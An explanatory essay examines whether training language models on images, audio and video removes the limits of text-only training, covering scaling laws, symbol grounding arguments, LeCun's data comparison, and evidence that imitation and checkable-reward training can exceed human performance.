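# Whether multimodal training removes the limits of text-only language models

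## What the claim is, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. With enough training, it can also answer questions, write software and work through mathematics. The early models were text-only, meaning that their training data contained only text, including program code. Developers now often train models on images, audio and video as well. Researchers call each kind of data, including text, a modality. A multimodal model learns from text and at least one other modality. The most common type, the vision-language model, takes in images and text and answers in text.

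Many researchers think the extra modalities do more than let a model look at pictures. The strong form of the claim is that learning from text has a ceiling and that training on other modalities removes it. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It calls text "a lossy compression of reality" and compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who have seen only the shadows of objects. It also warns that good text is nearly used up, while the visual world supplies endless signal, and concludes that progress requires modelling that world directly.

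The weak form is that images, audio and video are useful extra data, and that a model that takes them in can do jobs a text-only model cannot. This is much easier to accept than the strong form. Only the strong form implies that text-only models will stall at some point, however much computing power their developers use.

The strong form could also be wrong in two ways. Text-only training may have no ceiling that anyone will reach in practice, or it may have one that adding images does nothing to raise. It is hard to tell which, partly because people use "ceiling" to mean at least four different things.

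### Four limits

One limit is the supply of text. Models improve with more training data, but people have written a limited amount of text. A developer who has already trained on nearly every usable public web page cannot double the dataset by crawling the web again.

Another is that people never write down some facts about the world, or write them down too rarely for a model to learn them. Recipes tell the reader to knead dough until it is smooth, but hardly any describe how its surface changes from minute to minute.

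Training on human text also rewards a model for imitating what people write, including their mistakes. For example, a model that learns chess from the games of mediocre players does best at its training task by making the blunders they would make.

The last is lack of perception, which matters when a model is in use. A model with no image input cannot tell a doctor whether an X-ray shows a fracture unless someone first describes it in words.

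People often confuse missing facts with missing perception. A person who goes blind at forty can no longer see a staircase but still knows what one looks like. A model trained on text and later given a camera is roughly the opposite case, because it can now receive images but most of its knowledge still comes from words. Adding an image input addresses the perception limit almost by definition, but whether it helps with the other three limits is an empirical question. The introduction to *Beyond Language Modeling* argues only from supply and missing facts.

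### Next-token prediction, loss and scaling laws

Training starts by cutting text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model takes the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

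The loss measures how badly the predictions went. For a sequence of n tokens, Tong and colleagues write it as

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the i-th token, $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the parameters. Researchers usually report the average per token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms); at one in a hundred it adds 4.6; at certainty it adds nothing.

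Loss falls quite regularly as developers spend more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations in training. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. A common form is

$$L = E + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{b}$$

Here C is the compute, which researchers approximate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and $C_0$ and b are fitted constants. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E, the irreducible loss. According to the formula, no amount of scale removes this part of the error.

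In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a family of small models on text and images together and fitted this curve to their loss on plain text. They found E to be about 1.83 and b about 0.198. With that exponent, doubling the compute removes about 13% of the reducible part of the loss, and halving that part takes about 33 times the compute.

Why should there be an E at all? Because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure whether a letter that begins "Dear" goes on with "Anna" or "Tom". But the fitted value is not a constant of the language. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, use a longer formula with separate terms for model size N and data D,

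$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

and describe E as the lowest achievable loss on the dataset. Their fit gives 2.22 for plain text and 1.57 for image captions, and they list 1.69 from the earlier text-only study known as Chinchilla. The two text figures come from different data and different sets of models. *More Than Seeing* uses a more modest name for E, a "fitted loss offset", and the modesty seems right: nobody has trained a model with unlimited compute, so E is only the level at which the curve would flatten if it kept its shape.

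E is not the ceiling in the strong claim. A model whose loss had fallen to the true floor would be very capable, because it would predict the next line of a proof, or the reported result of an experiment, as well as the preceding words allow. E also does not measure what text omits. A fact that no text depends on adds nothing to the loss on text, so a model could reach the floor and still lack it.

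### How pictures, sound and video become tokens

Inside the network, each text token is a vector, which is a list of numbers. The same network can process anything that software can turn into a sequence of vectors, as long as each vector is the same length as a text token's.

Shukor and colleagues resize each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch holds 588 numbers, since each of its 196 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. A single learned layer converts these numbers into one vector, the same length as a text token's vector, and the 256 vectors are inserted into the sequence among the words. Other models, such as Meta's Chameleon, also match each vector to the nearest entry in a learned codebook, so that an image becomes a string of whole numbers, much as text does.

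Developers choose how many tokens represent an image. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and allows up to 1,536 tokens per image in its tests. An experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek uses about 384 for an image of roughly 800 by 800 pixels, according to IlSoftware.it's *DeepSeek V4 sorprende con la visione* (2026). A trillion image tokens is therefore not comparable to a trillion text tokens as an amount of data, and it may not be comparable to another developer's trillion image tokens.

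A second of sound starts as a list of often 16,000 air-pressure readings. Software cuts the list into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each of about 80 pitch bands per window. That gives 100 columns of numbers per second. A small network then merges neighbouring columns, which leaves 50 vectors per second in OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. An English speaker says two or three words per second, so speech takes more than ten times as many tokens as its transcript. The extra tokens carry tone of voice, accent and background noise, along with much useless information.

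Models usually process video as a series of pictures. Tong and colleagues take one frame per second, shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels and encode each frame separately, in order. At 256 tokens a frame, a ten-second clip comes to 2,560 tokens. Video can supply the physics missing from text only if the sampled frames capture it, and one frame per second can miss fast events. A glass that falls off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so most such falls happen entirely between two frames, and the model receives a picture of a glass on a table followed by one of pieces on the floor.

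### Late fusion and native training

One of the two main ways to build a multimodal model is late fusion, which attaches a separately trained image or audio encoder to a language model that first learned from text. An encoder is a network that turns a picture or a recording into vectors. *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (Keh, Mercat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe. Developers start with a finished text model and connect the encoder to it through a small projection block, which converts the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can use. They then train on images paired with text, and finally fine-tune on instructions and questions about images. DeepSeek's recent experimental model is an example. IlSoftware.it reports that the company added a vision encoder and an alignment module to its V4-Flash model and trained it further on images.

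Native multimodal pretraining instead trains one model from scratch on several modalities. Shukor and colleagues define it strictly, with no pre-trained language model and no pre-trained vision encoder. In practice the distinction is less clear. Tong and colleagues train their main network from scratch but by default feed it images through a frozen encoder that others had trained. Keh and colleagues introduced images when text training was 80% complete and measured a modest gain over waiting until it had finished. The term "late fusion" can also cause confusion, because Shukor and colleagues use it only for the layout, in which an encoder feeds a language model, and they train that layout from scratch too.

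This difference in training history matters a lot for judging the strong claim. When a late-fusion model does well, it shows that vision can be added to knowledge gained from text. It is weak evidence that the model learned anything general from images, since the language model may have already learned it from text. Tong and colleagues give this confound as their reason for training from scratch. The cleanest test compares natively trained models that differ only in whether their training included images.

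Multimodal models also differ in what they are trained to predict. In both studies by Wu and colleagues, the input sequence includes images, but the loss counts only text tokens, so the images serve as context for the text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of such designs, calls this class "multi-to-text". Tong and colleagues also train their model to predict images. They mix random noise into the vectors of a picture or video frame, train the network to predict the direction from the noise to the clean version, and penalise the squared error. The total loss is a weighted sum of the text and image losses.

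This affects two of the four limits. When the loss counts only text, a picture can teach the model something only if it helps to predict words in the same sequence. The model is unlikely to learn visual details that don't help with this, and a silent, uncaptioned video provides no training signal. The "endless" visual data in the strong claim is therefore usable only if the model also predicts images or developers can get captions for the data.

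### Where things stood in late 2026

The leading closed models, those whose developers keep the parameters private, accept images. These include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. Keh and colleagues count Gemini as natively multimodal but note that its training procedure is undocumented.

For most of 2026, some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were trained on multimodal data, while others apparently were not. Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in August as its flagship, is listed on Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3* (2026) as a text-generation model with no image input. That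 label does not prove what the training data contained, but Cloudflare's *Z.ai GLM-5.3 Flash now available on Workers AI* (2026) describes a smaller sibling, GLM-5.3 Flash, as the first natively multimodal model in the series, which implies that the flagship was not natively multimodal. TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* adds that GLM-5.3 kept its predecessor's base model and improved mainly through more training after pretraining.

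Strong text-only models are becoming rarer. In September, DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, which it advertises as having "native visual understanding" (DeepSeek, 2026). TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with vision support, in November. "Native" in a product announcement does not necessarily mean that the model was trained from scratch on all modalities. IlSoftware.it also used the word for DeepSeek's earlier experimental model, which was plainly late fusion. The shift is poor evidence for the strong claim, because customers want to send screenshots, charts and scanned documents, and that would be reason enough to add vision even if it taught the models nothing else.

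## Arguments that text leaves out part of the world

The worry that words alone cannot connect a machine to the world predates language models. In 1990, when many AI programs still manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, the psychologist Harnad compared such a program, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. An English speaker might eventually decipher the words by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language could not even start.

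The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. Harnad proposed that they get it through the senses. A system first learns to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input and attaches names to these categories. It can then learn new categories from descriptions, so someone who has never seen a zebra can recognise one from the description "a horse with stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applies this idea to whole dictionaries. Once enough words are grounded directly, the rest can be defined using them, but how many words that takes is an open question. So even the original argument requires sensory contact with only some things.

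Harnad also dismissed the idea that a finished symbol system needs only a camera and other peripherals, because he thought picking out the objects that symbols refer to was much harder than this implied. Late fusion looks rather like the approach he dismissed, and it works, although it includes further training on images paired with text.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ that pairs each expression with the communicative intents it can evoke. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and to understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it.

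In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself, and it handles small talk well. But when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help her.

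The octopus story supports two claims. The first is that the octopus does not grasp meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) traces this claim to the definition of meaning. If meaning includes a link to something outside language, a system that handles only language automatically lacks it. The second claim predicts that the octopus's replies will eventually reveal its lack of understanding. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

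The prediction that a system trained only on text would fail at unfamiliar practical questions has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models already often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. The octopus had overheard only two islanders, whereas the web has plenty of advice on problems like fending off a bear. Bender and Koller had said that the quantity of text didn't matter, but that seems to have been wrong about how a model behaves in conversation.

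In another, less discussed thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They expect it to fail, however many dogs it has seen and read about. They argue that images help only if something in the data links them to words, but they accept that text plus grounding data of this kind could teach a model meaning, at least in part.

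Bender and Koller make a similar concession about code. They argue that a model trained on all the Java on GitHub, but never shown a program running, has no way to learn what programs do. Critics replied that code often comes with unit tests, which are short checks that state what a piece of code should output. Bender and Koller say these tests provide partial grounding for a learner that can recognise them.

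### What the impossibility theorem assumes

How much could a learner get from such checks? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into mathematics. Their learner can consult an oracle, a device that always answers one type of question correctly:

$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in context } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

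Here e and e' are expressions in a language L, and κ is the text around them. The learner must produce a representation of each expression after finitely many questions. A second program, with no access to the oracle, must then determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2+6" does in arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the target expression, and records the position of the first match, so expressions with equal values get the same number.

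The learner can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages whose programs test whether a number n is less than a secret number. The secret is fixed within each language, and in one of them it is infinite, so the test is always true. Suppose the learner queries n = 1, 10 and 1,000 and gets "true" each time. The secret could be infinite or 1,001. Because the evidence is the same in both cases, the learner must produce the same representation, which will be wrong in one of them when n is 1,001. More queries do not help, because the secret can always be one more than the largest n tried.

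The theorem rests on several assumptions, and real text breaks most of them.

| Assumption | Real text | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| The surrounding text fixes what an expression refers to | "The dog" depends on which dog is in the room | Harder |
| Every answer is true | People lie, write fiction and disagree | Harder |
| The learner can ask about any pair of expressions | Writers cover only what they happened to care about | Harder |
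| The only evidence is whether two values match | Text also contains definitions and explanations, and often the secret itself ("M = 7") | Easier |
| The learner must be right in every context, with no upper limit on n | Human speakers make mistakes and still count as understanding | Easier |
| The learner has no reason to favour one language in the family over another | Some secrets are much more likely than others | Easier |

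Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural language, but they expect it to be, if anything, harder than code. That expectation seems too pessimistic about the last three rows. In a footnote, they note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find the secret number by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million.

The result also applies to multimodal models as much as to text-only ones, because finite evidence cannot settle infinitely many cases. A camera pointed at a screen while these programs ran would record a finite series of "true" outputs and leave the same doubt.

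### Which hand is the left one?

Even when Merrill and colleagues' learner succeeds, it gets only a numbering that shows which expressions match. More generally, the relations between words fix a structure but not what each word refers to, so different assignments of words to things can fit the same text equally well.

The clearest example is the Ozma problem, which the science writer Martin Gardner named after an early radio search for extraterrestrial life. Someone on Earth exchanges written messages with an alien who has excellent English, and wants to explain which hand is the left one without sending a picture. Saying that the heart is on the left doesn't help, because the alien doesn't know which side that is. Saying that left is west for someone facing north doesn't help either, because west is a quarter-turn anticlockwise from north, and anticlockwise means turning to the left. Coelho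 Mollo and Millière note that "left" is defined relative to "right".

An alien that receives only text from us cannot work out which side we call "left", however much we send. Suppose we swapped "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "anticlockwise" and "east" with "west" in everything humans have written. "Facing north, a quarter-turn clockwise leaves you facing east" would become "Facing north, a quarter-turn anticlockwise leaves you facing west", which is also true. "The heart is slightly to the left" would become "The heart is slightly to the right", which is false, but the new sentence would be true in a mirror-image world. Every message the alien receives therefore fits both our world and, if the meanings of these words are swapped, its mirror image.

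A physics experiment partly solves this problem. In 1956 Chien-Shiung Wu found that radioactive cobalt emits more electrons in one direction than in the opposite one, which distinguishes the experiment from its mirror image. The alien could follow written instructions for the experiment and work out which side is left from the result, but running it means observing the world.

A single shared example also settles the matter. One photograph of a cup and a plate, captioned "the cup is to the left of the plate", provides the one bit of information needed to rule out one of the two candidates. The text then determines the meanings of right, clockwise and east, and which side the heart is on. This works only if the photograph is not mirrored. Developers often flip training images at random to add variety to a dataset, and doing so here without changing the caption would destroy that information.

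Text does leave something out, but a very small amount of paired data can supply it, so this example gives no reason to train on trillions of image tokens.

### LeCun's byte count

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues from quantity instead. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports him telling a Paris conference in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. A later news story, 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), gives his arithmetic. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second:

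$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each:

$$(20 \text{ to } 30) \times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 60 \text{ to } 90 \text{ TB}$$

LeCun rounds both to about 100 TB and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

On these figures, the child has taken in only 1.3 to 1.9 times as much data as the language model. In a 2024 post on X, LeCun had estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second and that the child takes in fifty times as much data as the model, so the comparison depends heavily on a rough estimate of the optic nerve's data rate.

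Bytes are also a poor measure of information. Uncompressed high-definition video takes nearly 190 megabytes per second, but streaming services typically send it in under one because most of each frame repeats the last. LeCun's 2 megabytes can't be compressed as much, because the retina discards a lot before the signal reaches the optic nerve. But the signal is still repetitive, since a small child spends many hours looking at the same bedroom. Text can be compressed too. The fitted loss floors of roughly 1.7 to 2.2 nats per token correspond to about 2.4 to 3.2 bits, compared with the 24 bits in LeCun's count. Both totals are too high, and nobody knows by how much for vision.

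LeCun has answered that redundancy is useful because it lets a system learn by predicting one part of its input from another. He may well be right, but his point is about how easy visual data is to learn from, which a raw byte count does not measure.

Yann LeCun's wider argument offers little support for simply adding images to a language model. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models are getting really good at generating code but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He lists next-word prediction and the lack of lasting memory among their faults, and a vision-language model can have both faults.

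### What people born blind know about appearance

Children born blind miss all 115 TB of optic nerve data and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, so vision matters less to intelligence than the byte count suggests. They are hardly equivalent to a text-only model, since they can touch, hear and move around, but they do show that general intelligence does not require vision.

People born blind also learn a lot about how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

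Blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour, the feature that sighted participants found easiest to put into words. This would be surprising if blind people were just remembering what sighted people tell them. Blind participants' errors suggested that they were inferring an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. A 2021 follow-up by Kim and colleagues found something similar for colour itself. Blind adults were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned much as sighted adults did about which kinds of object would share a colour.

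A language model can infer much that its training text never states, but it may fail to learn an arbitrary fact, even one that is very easy to put into words. Large models are trained on far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime, which should help them learn such facts.

### Text as a projection of the world

The contrast between text and the optic nerve is a bit misleading, because sighted people wrote most of the text that models learn from. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more general version of this argument in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He said that text is a projection of the world, and that to predict it well, a network has to learn something about the process that produced it, including people and the world they live in.

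Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, treat text as a low-dimensional projection of human thought. A projection normally loses information, as a shadow does, but they point to a case where it loses less than expected. In some systems with several interacting variables, a researcher can record one variable over time, plot it against its own earlier values, and recover the geometry of the whole system, because the other variables leave traces in the recorded one. They consider text similar, and compare learning from it to working out gravity from the motion of the moon.

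The analogy has limits that match the Ozma problem. The Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, traces out two symmetrical wings, and one of its three variables behaves identically in both. Anyone who records only that variable cannot tell which wing the system is on, however long they watch. A variable that never affects the recorded one also cannot be recovered from the recording.

Piantadosi and Hill's main reply is that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", although the first refers to no obvious object and the other two refer to things that do not exist. People would still call something a postage stamp if it were made of glass or larger than a house, as long as someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, a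 concept's meaning comes mostly from its role among other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about that role. Studies of colour words, for example, suggest that text-trained models already have much of the right structure. Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus could not pick out a coconut, because it lacks parts of the concept, including what coconuts look like.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that structure alone is not enough for reference, because it is easy to find some mapping between a model's vectors and almost anything. They add that images do not automatically solve this. Linking the vector for the word "dog" to the vector for a picture of a dog connects two internal representations, but it does not explain what makes either of them about dogs.

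On this account, a model's words refer to things because of their causal history and a standard of success that depends on the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their words trace back to people who have. The words of a model trained on human text trace back to those people too. If training also rewards true answers, the model's outputs can be wrong about the world, not just about the next token. On this view, multimodal training is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen reached a similar view about inherited reference in 2024, and about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

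The two sides are partly talking about different things. A text-only model's word "left" may well refer to left, because that is what the people who wrote its training text meant by it. That doesn't mean the model could identify a left hand if given a camera. The Ozma argument holds for what the model can do, and what its words refer to has no obvious bearing on that.

### The versions that survive

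The argument that text alone cannot fix what words refer to still holds, but it does not limit how well a model can do on tasks posed and answered in words. A model that had left and right swapped would write the same sentences as one that had them correct, so no written exam could distinguish the two. The difference appears only when the model has to connect its words to a picture, a sound or a movement, and a few paired examples may then be enough to correct the swap.

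The argument about facts nobody writes down is more serious, at least for facts that text does not reveal even indirectly, through their effects. This is also the best reading of LeCun's position. 凤凰网 reports his view that text captures only a narrow, abstract slice of human knowledge and leaves models without solid intuitions about physics, causation and space. One labelled photograph could supply all the missing facts about left and right at once, but a model would need data that contains these other facts to learn them. The philosophical arguments cannot establish how many such facts there are, or how often they matter for problems stated in words.

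## Whether learning from human text caps ability at human level

Even if text contained every fact about the world, a model trained to imitate it might have the same limits as the people who wrote it. A perfect imitator would write as they do, and nothing in its training seems to make it more capable than they are. On this argument, a bigger network or a larger crawl of the web can only bring a model closer to the human level.

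A perfect imitator, used in the most obvious way, does no better than the best of the people it copies. But developers can use an imitator in other ways and keep training it after the imitation stage.

### A floor under the loss is not a cap on skill

Let p be the true probabilities of the next token, given the text so far, and q the model's probabilities. The model's average loss is the cross-entropy of p and q, which splits into two parts:

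$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence of the model from the text}}$$

The entropy depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. It is the lowest loss a model can reach, which E in a scaling law estimates. The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise.

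Suppose a web page records tosses of a fair coin. The entropy is 0.69 nats per toss. A model that always gives heads a probability of 90% has an average loss of 1.20, and the extra 0.51 is divergence. Even a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.69, but this loss doesn't measure its intelligence, because no amount of skill helps in guessing a fair coin.

Now take a list of very large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, smaller one first. Each number determines its factors, so their entropy is zero, yet nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. The whole loss on the factors is divergence, and a model could remove it only by factoring better than any person can. A model that reached the floor would therefore be superhuman at some tasks. (No realistic network would learn to factor such numbers. A fitted scaling law would count that failure in its E, so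 E can be higher than the true entropy.)

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, gives the prime number example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short essay against the imitation argument. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying two primes and putting the product first, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes that follow.

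His more realistic example is the results section of a scientific paper. Suppose a paper reports whether a new drug lowers blood pressure. The researchers learned the answer only by running the trial. A model that has read only the introduction and methods must assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. If it understands the drug better than the researchers did, it will predict their results better than they could have.

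Predicting someone's mistakes can also take more knowledge than making them. A chess coach who can tell which blunder a pupil is about to make knows more than the pupil, and could imitate the pupil's play convincingly while being a stronger player.

Training always rewards this kind of insight, but only weakly. If a model raises its probability for the drug's true outcome from 50% to 90%, its loss falls once, by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. A paper of 8,000 tokens at a loss of 2 per token has a total loss of 16,000, so the reduction is about 0.004%. Nearly all the remaining loss depends on wording. A model may therefore learn a great many turns of phrase before it learns the science.

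Yudkowsky also claims that predicting text is harder than being a human. Some commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* object that brains also predict signals from the senses, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison. Yudkowsky replied to the commenters that he meant only to rebut the claim that imitation stops at human level. That narrower point seems correct, but as other commenters noted, it does not show that any real network, with limited size and data, will get far past human level.

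A predictor's output can also understate its ability, because a model that can predict a beginner's blunders would still play them when continuing the beginner's game.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested one way to close this gap. They first proved that the imitation argument holds for a perfect imitator. Suppose k experts each answer an equal share of the questions. The model that minimises the loss gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score R is the average of their scores:

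$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x), \qquad R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

When a model picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its expected score is an average of the scores of the experts it imitates, so it cannot beat the best of them. But developers usually lower a setting called the temperature, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two possible moves at 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 shifts them to 69% and 31%. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

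Votes can beat voters. Take three experts who answer yes-or-no questions, each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If three experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such experts, it is right 92% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, voting gains nothing. If they err independently but each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is less accurate than a single expert, at 35.2%.

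Zhang and colleagues took about a billion human games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained small networks of 50 million parameters on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the moves, written as strings of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

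At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither clearly outperformed the best players in its training data. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Stockfish estimated that lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Those were probably positions where a weak player tends to blunder. Since different players blunder in different ways, the most popular move is often sound.

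The third model, trained on players up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. They found that players in this larger group chose more similar moves in common positions, so there was less scattered error for a vote to remove. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from three datasets and mostly from openings and endgames. All three models also ended up near 1500, so the experiment does not rule out that a network of this size, playing without a board, is unable to exceed that rating whatever it learns from.

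A vote can also only choose among moves that people already play. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. It does show that a text-only model can outperform each person it learned from, which is enough to refute the simple imitation argument. Outperforming all of them together takes something other than a vote.

### Rewards that a program can check

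One candidate is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The checker might compare a final answer with a known one, run code against tests, or verify a proof line by line. In the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model, attempt i at a problem gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

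where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for the others. It makes no difference whether a person would have written them.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 provides the clearest well-known example. The company trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text-only model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions to copy. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over many attempts raised it to 86.7%, the same effect as in the chess experiment. That is far above the average contestant's score, although the best students get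 full marks.

Later text-only models went further. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) lists DeepSeekMath-V2 among the systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek reports that the model solved five of the six problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the top human score was 90. Its rewards depended more on human judgment than R1-Zero's did, because a second model graded the proofs, and that grader was first trained on proofs scored by human experts.

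The extra ability comes from checking the model's attempts, which gives it information about them that no author could have written down. In mathematics this information is new only in a limited sense, since the axioms already imply every theorem and the checker does work that nobody had done. The result of a laboratory test, however, may not follow from anything already written.

Training with checkable rewards also helps with a problem raised by Yann LeCun, whose objection is relayed in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. A model that predicts human text well can still go wrong when it continues its own. If it writes in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, it continues as if the error were true, and its text drifts further from anything a person would write. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it gets practice at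 noticing and repairing such errors.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the leading reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) build a general programme on this idea. They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't produce superhuman ones in many important areas, because new theorems and discoveries are by definition missing from human data. They suggest that a model trained on the human thought of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

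They also criticise training on human ratings. If an expert judges a plan before anyone tries it, the model cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want rewards that measure consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or the measured strength of a new material. A person can still provide such a reward, for instance by eating a cake and reporting whether it tasted good.

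The main example in Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more, which a proof checker marked. All of this is text, so their way past the limits of imitation does not require images. They also want agents to act and observe far more widely, but feedback is what lets an agent do better than the people it learned from.

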